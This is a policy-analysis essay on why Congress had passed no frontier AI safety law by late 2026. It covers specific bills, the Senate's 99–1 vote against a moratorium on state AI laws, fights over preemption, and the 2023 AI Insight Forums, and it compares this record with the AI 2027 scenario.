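President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, and the House passed it 409–2. It regulates the people who post the images and the platforms that host them, and places no new obligations on companies that train image models.

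Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. It binds only Defense Department officials, but it shows that AGI is now a respectable enough subject for a defense bill. It could eventually make the government better informed than the Congress in *AI 2027*, whose members learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper.

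Congress had passed AI legislation in a defense bill before. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, became law as part of the defense act for fiscal 2021. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and two-thirds of each chamber voted to override him. The AI measure survived the veto, but only because members wanted the rest of the bill.

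The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, passed the Senate on January 13, 2026 but had not become law, according to the legislative tracker of the law firm Steptoe (2026). The same tracker lists the NO FAKES Act, which would give people property rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness, as only introduced. Its subject is about as narrow as the DEFIANCE Act's, so a narrow subject isn't enough to get a bill moving.

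In July 2026, the House Science Committee advanced the parts of Obernolte's draft that went to it. Saxena reports in one place that all eleven bills cleared the committee, and in another that only those within its jurisdiction did. None had reached the House floor by September 17.

Bills to control AI chips have gone further. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance the AI OVERWATCH Act, which as introduced would have given Congress 30 days' notice before the government approved certain sales of advanced chips to China. Congress could then have blocked a sale by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The full House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export licensing to companies that use controlled equipment remotely.

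By December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills into the final defense bill for fiscal 2027, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century. If it does so again, it will have imposed real obligations on the AI industry, though they will apply to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, not to developers of frontier models.

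The table groups the measures by who would have new duties and gives the status of each as of early December 2026, unless it notes an earlier date.

| Measure | Sponsors | Who would have new duties | Furthest stage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Frontier developers: get a license | Published | Never became a bill |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I), Hassan (D) | Frontier developers: undergo federal review for extreme risks | Introduced | Congress ended weeks later |
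| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Frontier developers: submit information before deployment | Introduced | No vote, despite the sponsors' request |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D), Franklin (R) and others | Frontier developers: audits, risk plans, incident reports | In committee | Preemption; House recess |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Frontier developers: keep a way to shut systems down | Introduced | No floor time |
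| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Frontier developers: pause, then seek approval | Introduced | Scope; opposition to any pause |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Banks (R) in the Senate | Chipmakers: limits on sales to China | Negotiators put it in the defense bill | Final passage |
| DEFIANCE Act | Durbin (D), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | People who make or share sexual deepfakes: liable to lawsuits | Passed the Senate | No House passage by August 2026 |
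| Section 1535, defense act for fiscal 2026 | Part of the annual defense bill | Pentagon: set up a committee | Law | None |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | People who post intimate images, and platforms | Law | None |

### Committees and floor time

The first difficulty for a frontier AI bill is deciding which committees should consider it. Each committee has jurisdiction over particular subjects, and AI safety touches commerce, energy, national security, science and the courts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act went through one committee in each chamber, but the Great American AI Act would have needed up to eight in the House, and the chair of any one of them could have slowed it by not acting on it.

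Splitting the draft let the research and workforce parts advance on their own, but the safety rules could no longer move with them. To fix this, Obernolte planned to recombine the pieces for a single floor vote in December, which would require the House leadership's agreement.

Lieu tried another way around the committees, privately pitching Democratic leaders on a bipartisan select committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea after the November election to protect their own jurisdictions. These members were Democrats, and most Democrats say they want guardrails, so disputes over jurisdiction can delay a bill even among people who agree on its purpose.

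A bill that leaves committee needs floor time, and a contested bill uses a lot of it in the Senate. After the majority leader files a motion to end debate, senators wait a day before voting on it, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. Opponents can force this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, which can take a week or more. Under unanimous consent, a bill can pass in minutes if no senator objects. This helps a bill against sexual deepfakes because few senators want to be seen defending the people who make them, but a bill to license or audit the country's most valuable companies is almost certain to draw an objection.

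In September 2026, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, didn't expect any AI measure to be ready for a vote, citing the short work period and other priorities, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Florida Republican Rick Scott listed Congress's unfinished business, including election security and a budget, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*. Republican senators didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week.

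The House has less trouble with debate time because the majority can limit it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed there under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. For frontier bills, the constraint was the Speaker's calendar. On September 16, 107 Democrats, about half the number needed to pass a bill in a full House, asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards.

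### Sixty votes and the bargain over preemption

No frontier bill has got far enough to test the Senate's 60-vote threshold, so the threshold does not by itself explain the gridlock. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025 and 2026, so a bill with all of their votes would still have needed seven Democrats. The threshold still affects what members write, because sponsors know they need the other party. Most of the frontier proposals had sponsors from both parties.

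The Senate can find 60 votes on issues related to AI. On November 9, 2026, it voted 73–25 to advance a federal permitting bill that also addresses data centers' effect on electricity bills, according to Crowell & Moring. Data centers gave senators of both parties something to offer voters, whereas what one party most wants in a frontier AI bill is often what the other most dislikes.

The FRONTIER Act's central compromise is to impose federal safety duties on developers and preempt some state AI laws. Developers would get one set of national rules in place of several state ones, and people worried about catastrophic risk would get nationwide requirements for audits and incident reports. The act would preempt state rules on what developers do before deployment, including California's rules on disclosing training data. Trahan's office told Saxena that the act would also put the frontier safety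 laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. States could still enforce general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights, and their rules on how people use AI.

Democrats from states with strong AI laws would be giving up those laws if Congress overrode them. California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which showed that senators would not give up state power without getting something in return.

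State laws could also make a federal deal easier. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Capitol Forum reporter Rebecca Kern says a federal bill modeled on the New York and Illinois laws would meet less resistance from industry because OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape those laws. She also thinks Democrats might hold out for stronger safeguards in the next Congress instead of accepting concessions in this one. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. Republicans have less reason to vote for a bill that protects more state laws, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December 1.

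Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. A bill with those requirements and no preemption might attract both groups, but it would lose members whose main goal is preemption. The disagreement is therefore partly about who should regulate AI, as well as whether anyone should.

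Even a bill with no binding duties can take years. The Future of AI Innovation Act would authorize the federal AI standards center to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Cantwell reintroduced it in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). In the previous Congress, Thune and Klobuchar got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee, but it never became law. These cases weaken the argument that bills fail only because they restrict frontier developers. Most bills on any subject fail, and a few of the AI bills would have failed whatever they contained.

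### The President's opposition

On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears about AI taking over the world a hoax. He also claimed that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart President. The White House in *AI 2027* takes a very similar position, relying on powers it already has. Hawley replied that he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally, but he wanted a law so that people could be sure it would continue.

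A credible veto threat raises the votes sponsors need from 60 senators and 218 representatives to as many as 67 and 290. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore advises that AI bills without veto-proof support will need backing from both parties or attachment to a must-pass bill. Johnson had little reason to spend floor time on a bill his own party's President had dismissed the day before.

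Johnson objected that a moratorium on AI development would lose America its lead over China. That is a serious argument against the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes a pause, but it doesn't apply to the Kill Switch Act or to the FRONTIER Act, which would let companies keep building models under most circumstances. He also said that the companies could police themselves. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but also wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then put into law. Cantwell wanted independent testing and federal standards from the start.

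On September 29, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies agreed to measures such as internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to public alarm in October 2027 by setting up the joint committee and announcing that oversight is in place. In both cases, the President offers an arrangement with the companies while members of Congress are asking for more. The accord differs in that it doesn't give Trump control over any company's models.

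The chip bills are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the President's influence. In 2025 Republican Senator Jim Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips before Nvidia and others could sell them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators took it out of the defense bill. A year later, Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act stayed in the defense bill. Trump had repeatedly said that China shouldn't be able to buy the chips this act covers, so the White House had less reason to object.

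The scenario also has Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admit in November 2026 to an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, after which members of both parties become much more hostile to the company. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the scandal from that of the President's position. But the earlier case is evidence of deference, since members dropped a provision after the White House came out against it. It also shows that a provision in a must-pass bill can still be removed in the final negotiation, which is usually when the administration asks for changes.

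Presidential opposition can't explain the whole record. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the Romney group's proposal failed in 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was President. He favored more AI regulation than Trump and had signed an executive order that required some developers to report safety test results. In those years each party controlled one chamber, and the proposals came late or weren't yet bills. By September 2026 there were more bills, and they drew more public attention, so the President's opposition probably mattered more.

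Industry opposition explains Congress's inaction less well than it used to. Rahm Emanuel, who had been Barack Obama's chief of staff, said that September that he had never known an industry to ask for regulation. The leading AI developers had asked for it, and Congress still did nothing before the recess. But companies can support regulation in general while opposing particular bills, so their public statements don't prove that they had stopped lobbying against legislation.

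### Which form of the claim survives

The TAKE IT DOWN Act disproves the claim that Congress can't legislate on AI at all, but the claim that it passes no frontier law held from 2023 to early December 2026. It is less clear whether this is gridlock. None of the seven frontier proposals lost a cloture vote, and no President vetoed one. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors in mid-November, so even counting Obernolte, fewer than 3% of House members had sponsored or cosponsored it. By that measure, the simplest explanation is that too few members wanted this bill.

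Cosponsor counts probably understate the demand for AI safeguards, because Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, just before the August recess, and the members who wanted safeguards were spread over several competing bills. Roll Call reported in September that neither party had united behind a plan. This fits the definition of gridlock fairly well, since many members wanted some law but couldn't agree on a text. It is an early form, in which nobody has yet written a compromise for the Senate to block.

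*AI 2027* gives four reasons why Congress can't stop OpenBrain, and the record supports them unevenly. Congress has been slow, and it is divided, though more over preemption and the strength of federal standards than simply by party. Deference is clearest in Johnson's position and in the fate of the GAIN AI Act. Other Republicans deferred less, since Hawley kept pushing for a vote after Trump's post and Thune kept negotiating. The last reason, that Congress is too out of the loop, fits September 2026 badly. Members still hadn't voted by then, even though they knew about the Hugging Face break-in and had heard the companies' own warnings. In the scenario, Congress gets such information only from a leak.

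The main uncertainty in applying this record to the scenarios is whether a worse event would change that. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Solender observed that cross-party lawmaking now tends to follow crises, citing the first major gun safety law in decades among other examples. Congress passed that law in June 2022, about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The law is a useful comparison because guns divide the parties at least as much as AI does, and because it contained new rules as well as money.

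In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Congress passes a long-debated bill after four hospital patients die, whereas nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in. The long-debated bill is plausible, because Hawley and Blumenthal introduced one with a similar Energy Department program in September 2025. They would have to reintroduce it when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

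## The 99-1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws

The FRONTIER Act offers preemption as one half of a bargain, but in 2025 Congress considered preemption alone. That May, the House passed a budget bill containing President Trump's tax cuts and a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

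### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The budget bill was moving through reconciliation, and a plain ban on state laws has too little effect on the budget to be allowed under that procedure. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money and renamed it a "temporary pause". States that wanted new funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas, would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that this version complied, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog.

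Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. The new funding was $500 million, or about $10 million a state on average, which a large state could easily do without. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said on June 25 that the bill held hostage the whole program's $42 billion. The text of a later version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), suggests a basis for her figure. If a state took any of the new money and then enforced its AI laws, the Commerce Department could take back grant funds it had awarded to that state, and the wording does not limit this to the new money. A state could avoid the risk only by turning down its share of the new money.

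By the end of June, the opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Four Republican senators had opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate. The Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Cruz's side argued that without a pause, states would end up "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation", according to committee talking points quoted in Reason.

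### A deal that lasted less than a day

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the four, reached a compromise with Cruz over the last weekend of June that shortened the pause from ten years to five. States could go on enforcing generally applicable laws on subjects such as deceptive business practices, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But those laws could apply to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden", so a company sued over a chatbot that harmed a child could have argued that the burden was undue. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected a great deal of litigation and a new patchwork of state rules.

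The rest of the text was broad enough to cover state rules on "automated decision systems", which included any statistical score that materially influences a person's decision. The pause could therefore have applied to state rules written for automated credit checks or tenant screening. It could also have applied to a state law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans. The exemptions protected children and performers, but none mentioned catastrophic risk.

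Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the deal terrific. Blackburn pulled out less than 24 hours after agreeing to it. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's safety and online privacy. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) printed her full statement. Blackburn then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strike the whole section.

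The Senate was by then partway through a 27-hour series of votes on amendments. Majority Leader John Thune read out a list that still included both the compromise and the amendment to strike the moratorium. Cruz called up the compromise, and the clerk announced it as a proposal from Blackburn and Cruz, although Blackburn had disowned it hours earlier. Cruz told colleagues that the deal would have passed easily if the other side hadn't backed out. He blamed outside interests and named China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and the head of a teachers' union among the deal's opponents, but did not mention the 17 Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise, saying that many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which records no names.

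Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, and listed bills on privacy, digital replicas and AI-generated content that Congress had failed to pass while the states passed theirs. She overstated this, since Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act six weeks earlier. But she used Congress's inaction as a reason to reject the moratorium. A five-year pause on state laws would leave only a short gap if Congress could be trusted to write federal rules, but otherwise Americans would have hardly any AI rules until 2030.

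The Senate voted at about 4:30 a.m., according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Congressional Record prints the vote as roll call 363 under June 30, the day the sitting began. It lists Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted against striking the moratorium, and Cruz among the 99 in favor. Tillis had already announced that he would vote against the whole bill, according to The Washington Times (2025), so he voted to keep the moratorium in a package he opposed. The Senate passed the bill without the moratorium, 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version, 218–214, on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day.

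### How many senators opposed a moratorium

Cruz voted to strike his own measure, so the result can't mean that 99 senators opposed a moratorium. The numbers from before the deal collapsed suggest a nearly even split. Democrats held 47 seats and were united against the provision, so with all four Republican dissenters there would have been 51 votes to strike it. Blackburn's compromise removed one of those votes, and an amendment fails on a 50–50 tie, so the moratorium could have survived by a single vote. Cruz claimed it would have passed easily, but for that the exemptions must have won over other senators too. The Senate never voted on the compromise, so his claim can't be checked.

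Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by holding out. A vote against her amendment was a vote for the harsher ten-year version, which was going to lose anyway. The leadership also needed the provision removed to pass the bill. With Tillis and Rand Paul opposed, Thune could lose only one more Republican, and in the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among the members refusing to back the final bill if the AI language stayed in. Republicans who liked the moratorium had good reason to give it up for tax cuts they cared about far more. The 99–1 tally was recorded only because Blackburn did not accept a voice vote.

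The lopsided result still has some meaning, because senators often vote for lost causes. Just before the moratorium vote, Bernie Sanders proposed cutting Medicare drug prices in half and adding dental, hearing and vision coverage. His amendment needed 60 votes and had no chance, but all 47 Democrats and independents voted for it to show their voters where they stood. Only Tillis cast such a vote for the moratorium. Almost no senators wanted a public record of voting to suspend state AI laws, whatever they believed in private.

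### Preemption after the vote

After the vote, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the moratorium had started, promised to keep working on preemption. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that by November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again trying to block enforcement of state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, told Courier Newsroom, "I don't see the nexus between that issue and the defense bill."

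In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill would not include the provision but said it could resurface elsewhere (Grande, 2025, *State AI Law Ban Cut From Defense Bill As Fight Continues*). MeriTalk reported that the final text left it out even though Trump and leading Republicans supported it. The December defeat is better evidence of congressional independence than the 99–1 vote because it came in a different bill, after Republicans had spent five months with the chance to find workable language.

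Trump responded with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Within six months of the Senate's vote, the administration was again using broadband money to pressure states, this time without Congress. An executive order directs federal officials and can't cancel a state's law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts how Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made that argument against every federal move since.

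The administration kept opposing state AI laws by other means in 2026. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI and considered it unfixable. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had written the bill, and a state House committee had approved it without dissent. It died in the Utah Senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters.

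In March the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which needed a statute to take effect. On July 1, a year to the day after the Senate's vote, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act, wherever the two conflict. Colorado's governor had already signed a replacement for that act in May, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it but before any court had ruled. The replacement relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it removes many important safety and testing requirements.

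The administration can therefore get part of what Congress refused to grant. It is hard to say how much the pressure affected the outcomes in Utah and Colorado, because state bills die and get watered down for many reasons. The pressure hasn't stopped states from passing AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it. By the CCIA's count, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

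Preemption returned to Congress in proposals that also included federal duties. The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Within two weeks of the draft's release, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the preemption clause, warning that the industry would use it in court to strike down state measures. The narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would protect state laws on minors and state purchasing.

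Some people who want strong regulation think even that gives up too much, because states could no longer tighten their frontier laws and only Congress, which has never passed one, could act. Others think the trade is worth making. Anton Leicht argues, as summarized in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that carrying out the bill would start building the federal capacity needed to govern AI, and that holding out for a better bill from a Democratic Congress would lose time. How good the trade is depends on how fast AI is moving. If dangerous systems are two years away, a three-year freeze on state rules would still be in force when they arrive. Fiefia made a similar complaint at a panel on December 1, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

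Industry would gain much less from Trahan's November rewrite, which would leave stricter state laws in place. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at the same panel that his goal was a harmonized national approach, which the rewrite doesn't guarantee. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia wasn't confident Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and that Butler didn't expect one to be signed in that time. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any preemption statute.

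### Deadlocked, compliant or just hard to move

Deadlock alone doesn't explain the Senate's vote in July 2025. The moratorium had passed the House and was in the Senate's text, so it would have become law if senators had not acted to remove it. Gridlock is still the usual shorthand for Congress and AI, however. Axios' *First look* (2026), reporting on a July essay that called for an international deal to slow the race to superintelligence, said its authors faced "a gridlocked Congress".

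A compliant Congress would also have let the moratorium through, since the President praised the compromise and two of the largest technology companies badly wanted a pause. The July 2025 vote is therefore weak evidence against the deference to the President that *AI 2027* assumes. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium three days later, so members never had to choose between defying him on AI and passing his tax cuts. A President fighting to keep control of the most powerful AI in the world would presumably push Congress much harder.

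The December defense bill further complicates the claim that Congress defers to the White House. Its negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act on chip sales, which the White House opposed, but they also dropped preemption, which the White House wanted. Dropping the chip bill looks like deference on its own, but the two decisions together look more like the usual handling of a must-pass bill, in which negotiators remove whatever could cost them votes, regardless of who wants it.

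Blocking a measure is much easier than passing one. Striking the moratorium needed 51 votes on one night, while a frontier AI law has to survive every stage from committee to the President's desk. Opponents of a measure also don't have to agree on why they oppose it. Reason reported that Rand Paul saw the moratorium as federal overreach that would cut off experiments by the states, while Cantwell wanted to save consumer protections and Blackburn was concerned about children and performers. All three could vote to strike it, but they would have had great trouble writing a federal AI law together. Cantwell said after the vote that it would let senators work on a national framework, but seventeen months later they hadn't passed one.

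The objection is right, so the 99–1 vote is very weak evidence of whether Congress can regulate AI. The moratorium, a failed attempt to deregulate, also fits the definition of gridlock better than most of the frontier bills do, and it is the clearest case in federal AI policy so far. Many members wanted preemption, the House had passed it, and it stalled at an identifiable point because Cruz and Blackburn couldn't reach a lasting agreement on the text. None of the frontier safety bills got that far.

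Scenario writers can learn from the vote that Congress tends to preserve existing law. In 2025 that included a growing body of state law, so congressional inaction left companies facing more regulation than the moratorium's supporters wanted. This tendency checks the President only where he needs a new statute. In *AI 2027* he amends a contract and invokes the Defense Production Act, and neither requires one. But exempting robot factories from ordinary rules in the special economic zones of early 2028 would probably mean overriding state laws on land use and construction as well as federal laws. After the 2025 vote, it is hard to believe that Congress would readily agree.

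### Room for state law in the scenarios

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, treats state law as something for the White House to preempt on OpenBrain's behalf. Three months later, the Senate refused to preempt state AI laws by statute. States take no part in the scenario's decisions about Agent-4. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a later scenario was deliberately optimistic about government, which in that story does what he and his co-authors recommend. Such a scenario is useful for finding holes in a plan, but it can't show whether Congress or the states would go along with the plan.

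One way to test whether the omission matters is to add a plausible state law to the story. Fiefia's Utah bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. Under a law like that, some of the employees who lose their jobs in May 2027 over fears of leaks might have gone to court, although judges rarely second-guess decisions about security clearances. State officials might also have heard about Agent-4 before the newspapers did. That would be enough to move the leak weeks or months earlier, and because so much of the story happens in 2027, the public argument could then come before the decisive vote.

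A state probably couldn't have stopped OpenBrain, because by then the company was working under a Pentagon contract and valid federal orders would have preempted state law. States would matter most before the federal government takes control, and in accidents unrelated to national security.

The hospital deaths in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario are an accident of this kind, but the states do nothing about them. In reality, state courts would hear most of the families' lawsuits, and a state attorney general could open an investigation within days, under existing laws.

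## Hearings without law: the 2023 AI Insight Forums and what followed

Congress can start asking questions about as fast as a state attorney general can, and since 2023 its members have asked many about AI. The hearings-without-law assumption is that they gather information in public and no statute follows. The best test of it is the AI Insight Forums, a series of nine meetings that weren't public. Four senators, led by Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then majority leader, hosted the forums between September and December 2023 and invited more than 150 experts. Unlike many hearings, the forums had a stated legislative goal, which Schumer gave in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* as "building a foundation for bipartisan AI policy that Congress can pass".

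### Why Schumer went around the committees

The best-known early hearing on the new chatbots took place on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licenses. The hearing plausibly led Blumenthal and Hawley to include a licensing requirement in the framework they published that September. Their 2025 bill relies on evaluations instead. Altman had also changed his mind by then, telling another Senate hearing in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead.

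Schumer announced the forums in June 2023 because he thought ordinary hearings were too slow. "By the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new," he said, according to MeriTalk. He wanted the forums to run alongside committee hearings so that Congress could produce AI policy in months rather than years. He and his co-hosts, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, also chose forums because AI doesn't fit neatly into the work of any single committee, as they explain in the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Great American AI Act ran into the same difficulty three years after the forums.

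Unlike a hearing, each forum was a private discussion among the guests, moderated by the hosts. Axios (2023) reported that the schedule for the first one, on September 13, didn't let other senators make remarks or ask questions. More than 65 senators came anyway to listen to 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) is the fullest public record of the series. The second forum, on October 24, covered innovation, and two on November 1 covered the workforce and high-impact uses such as lending and health care. Elections and privacy followed on November 8, and copyright and transparency on November 29. The last two forums, on December 6, covered catastrophic risk and national security.

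Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed-door sessions for tech giants a terrible precedent and asked why the hosts had shut out even the press. The advocacy group Fight for the Future objected too. About 60% of the guests that day were well-known figures from large technology companies. Later forums were more balanced, and by the sixth, industry had sent 44 of the 108 guests and civil society nearly 40. The national security forum was less balanced again, with 21 guests who came largely from technology and defense and included two civil liberties groups and one union.

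The hosts defended the format as a way to get an "unvarnished discussion", and some guests spoke more freely than they would have at a hearing. The head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI benefited, getting a notable amount of airtime at the fourth forum. That session gave 16 guests two hours, so an equal share would have been seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity, told Miller that she never got a second chance to raise discrimination in bank algorithms.

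### What the senators heard about frontier risk

The eighth forum came closest to the scenario writers' concerns. Schumer opened it by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their p(doom) and p(hope), the probabilities they put on disaster and on a good outcome from AGI. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about human extinction, gave a figure in the double digits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, refused to give one. He argued that people shouldn't forecast doom like the weather, because they will decide whether it happens.

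Several guests put the probability at zero. Russell said afterwards that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter, and that he was surprised the senators had invited them. The published written statements don't show whether he was right, because he was describing spoken remarks in a closed room. Others argued that discrimination and disinformation deserved attention first, partly because dealing with them might prevent larger harms later. The second hour was for solutions, and Russell complained that many people had said there was no risk while nobody claimed to know how to control such a system.

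This session was the Senate's most direct discussion of losing control of AI, but only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, joined the four hosts for any part of it. It drew more staffers and other guests than usual. Five senators besides the hosts came to the national security forum that day. Many more senators, over 65, had attended the first forum because it had famous guests and was a novelty.

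### From the roadmap to the statute book

Schumer said on November 29, 2023 that legislation was "months, not days, not years" away. A week later Rounds told reporters that the group had "five or six" bills in mind, but he wouldn't name them, Axios reported in *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). On May 15, 2024 the four senators published a 31-page roadmap that listed areas of agreement, encouraged committees to write bills on them, and included a spending target of $32 billion a year. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) noted in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that it didn't propose or even contemplate a comprehensive AI law.

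On frontier AI, the senators' clearest requests were for funding for the US AI Safety Institute, for tools the nuclear weapons agency could use to evaluate models, and for work on AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks. They mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in the introduction. They didn't take up the licensing agency that Altman had proposed a year earlier.

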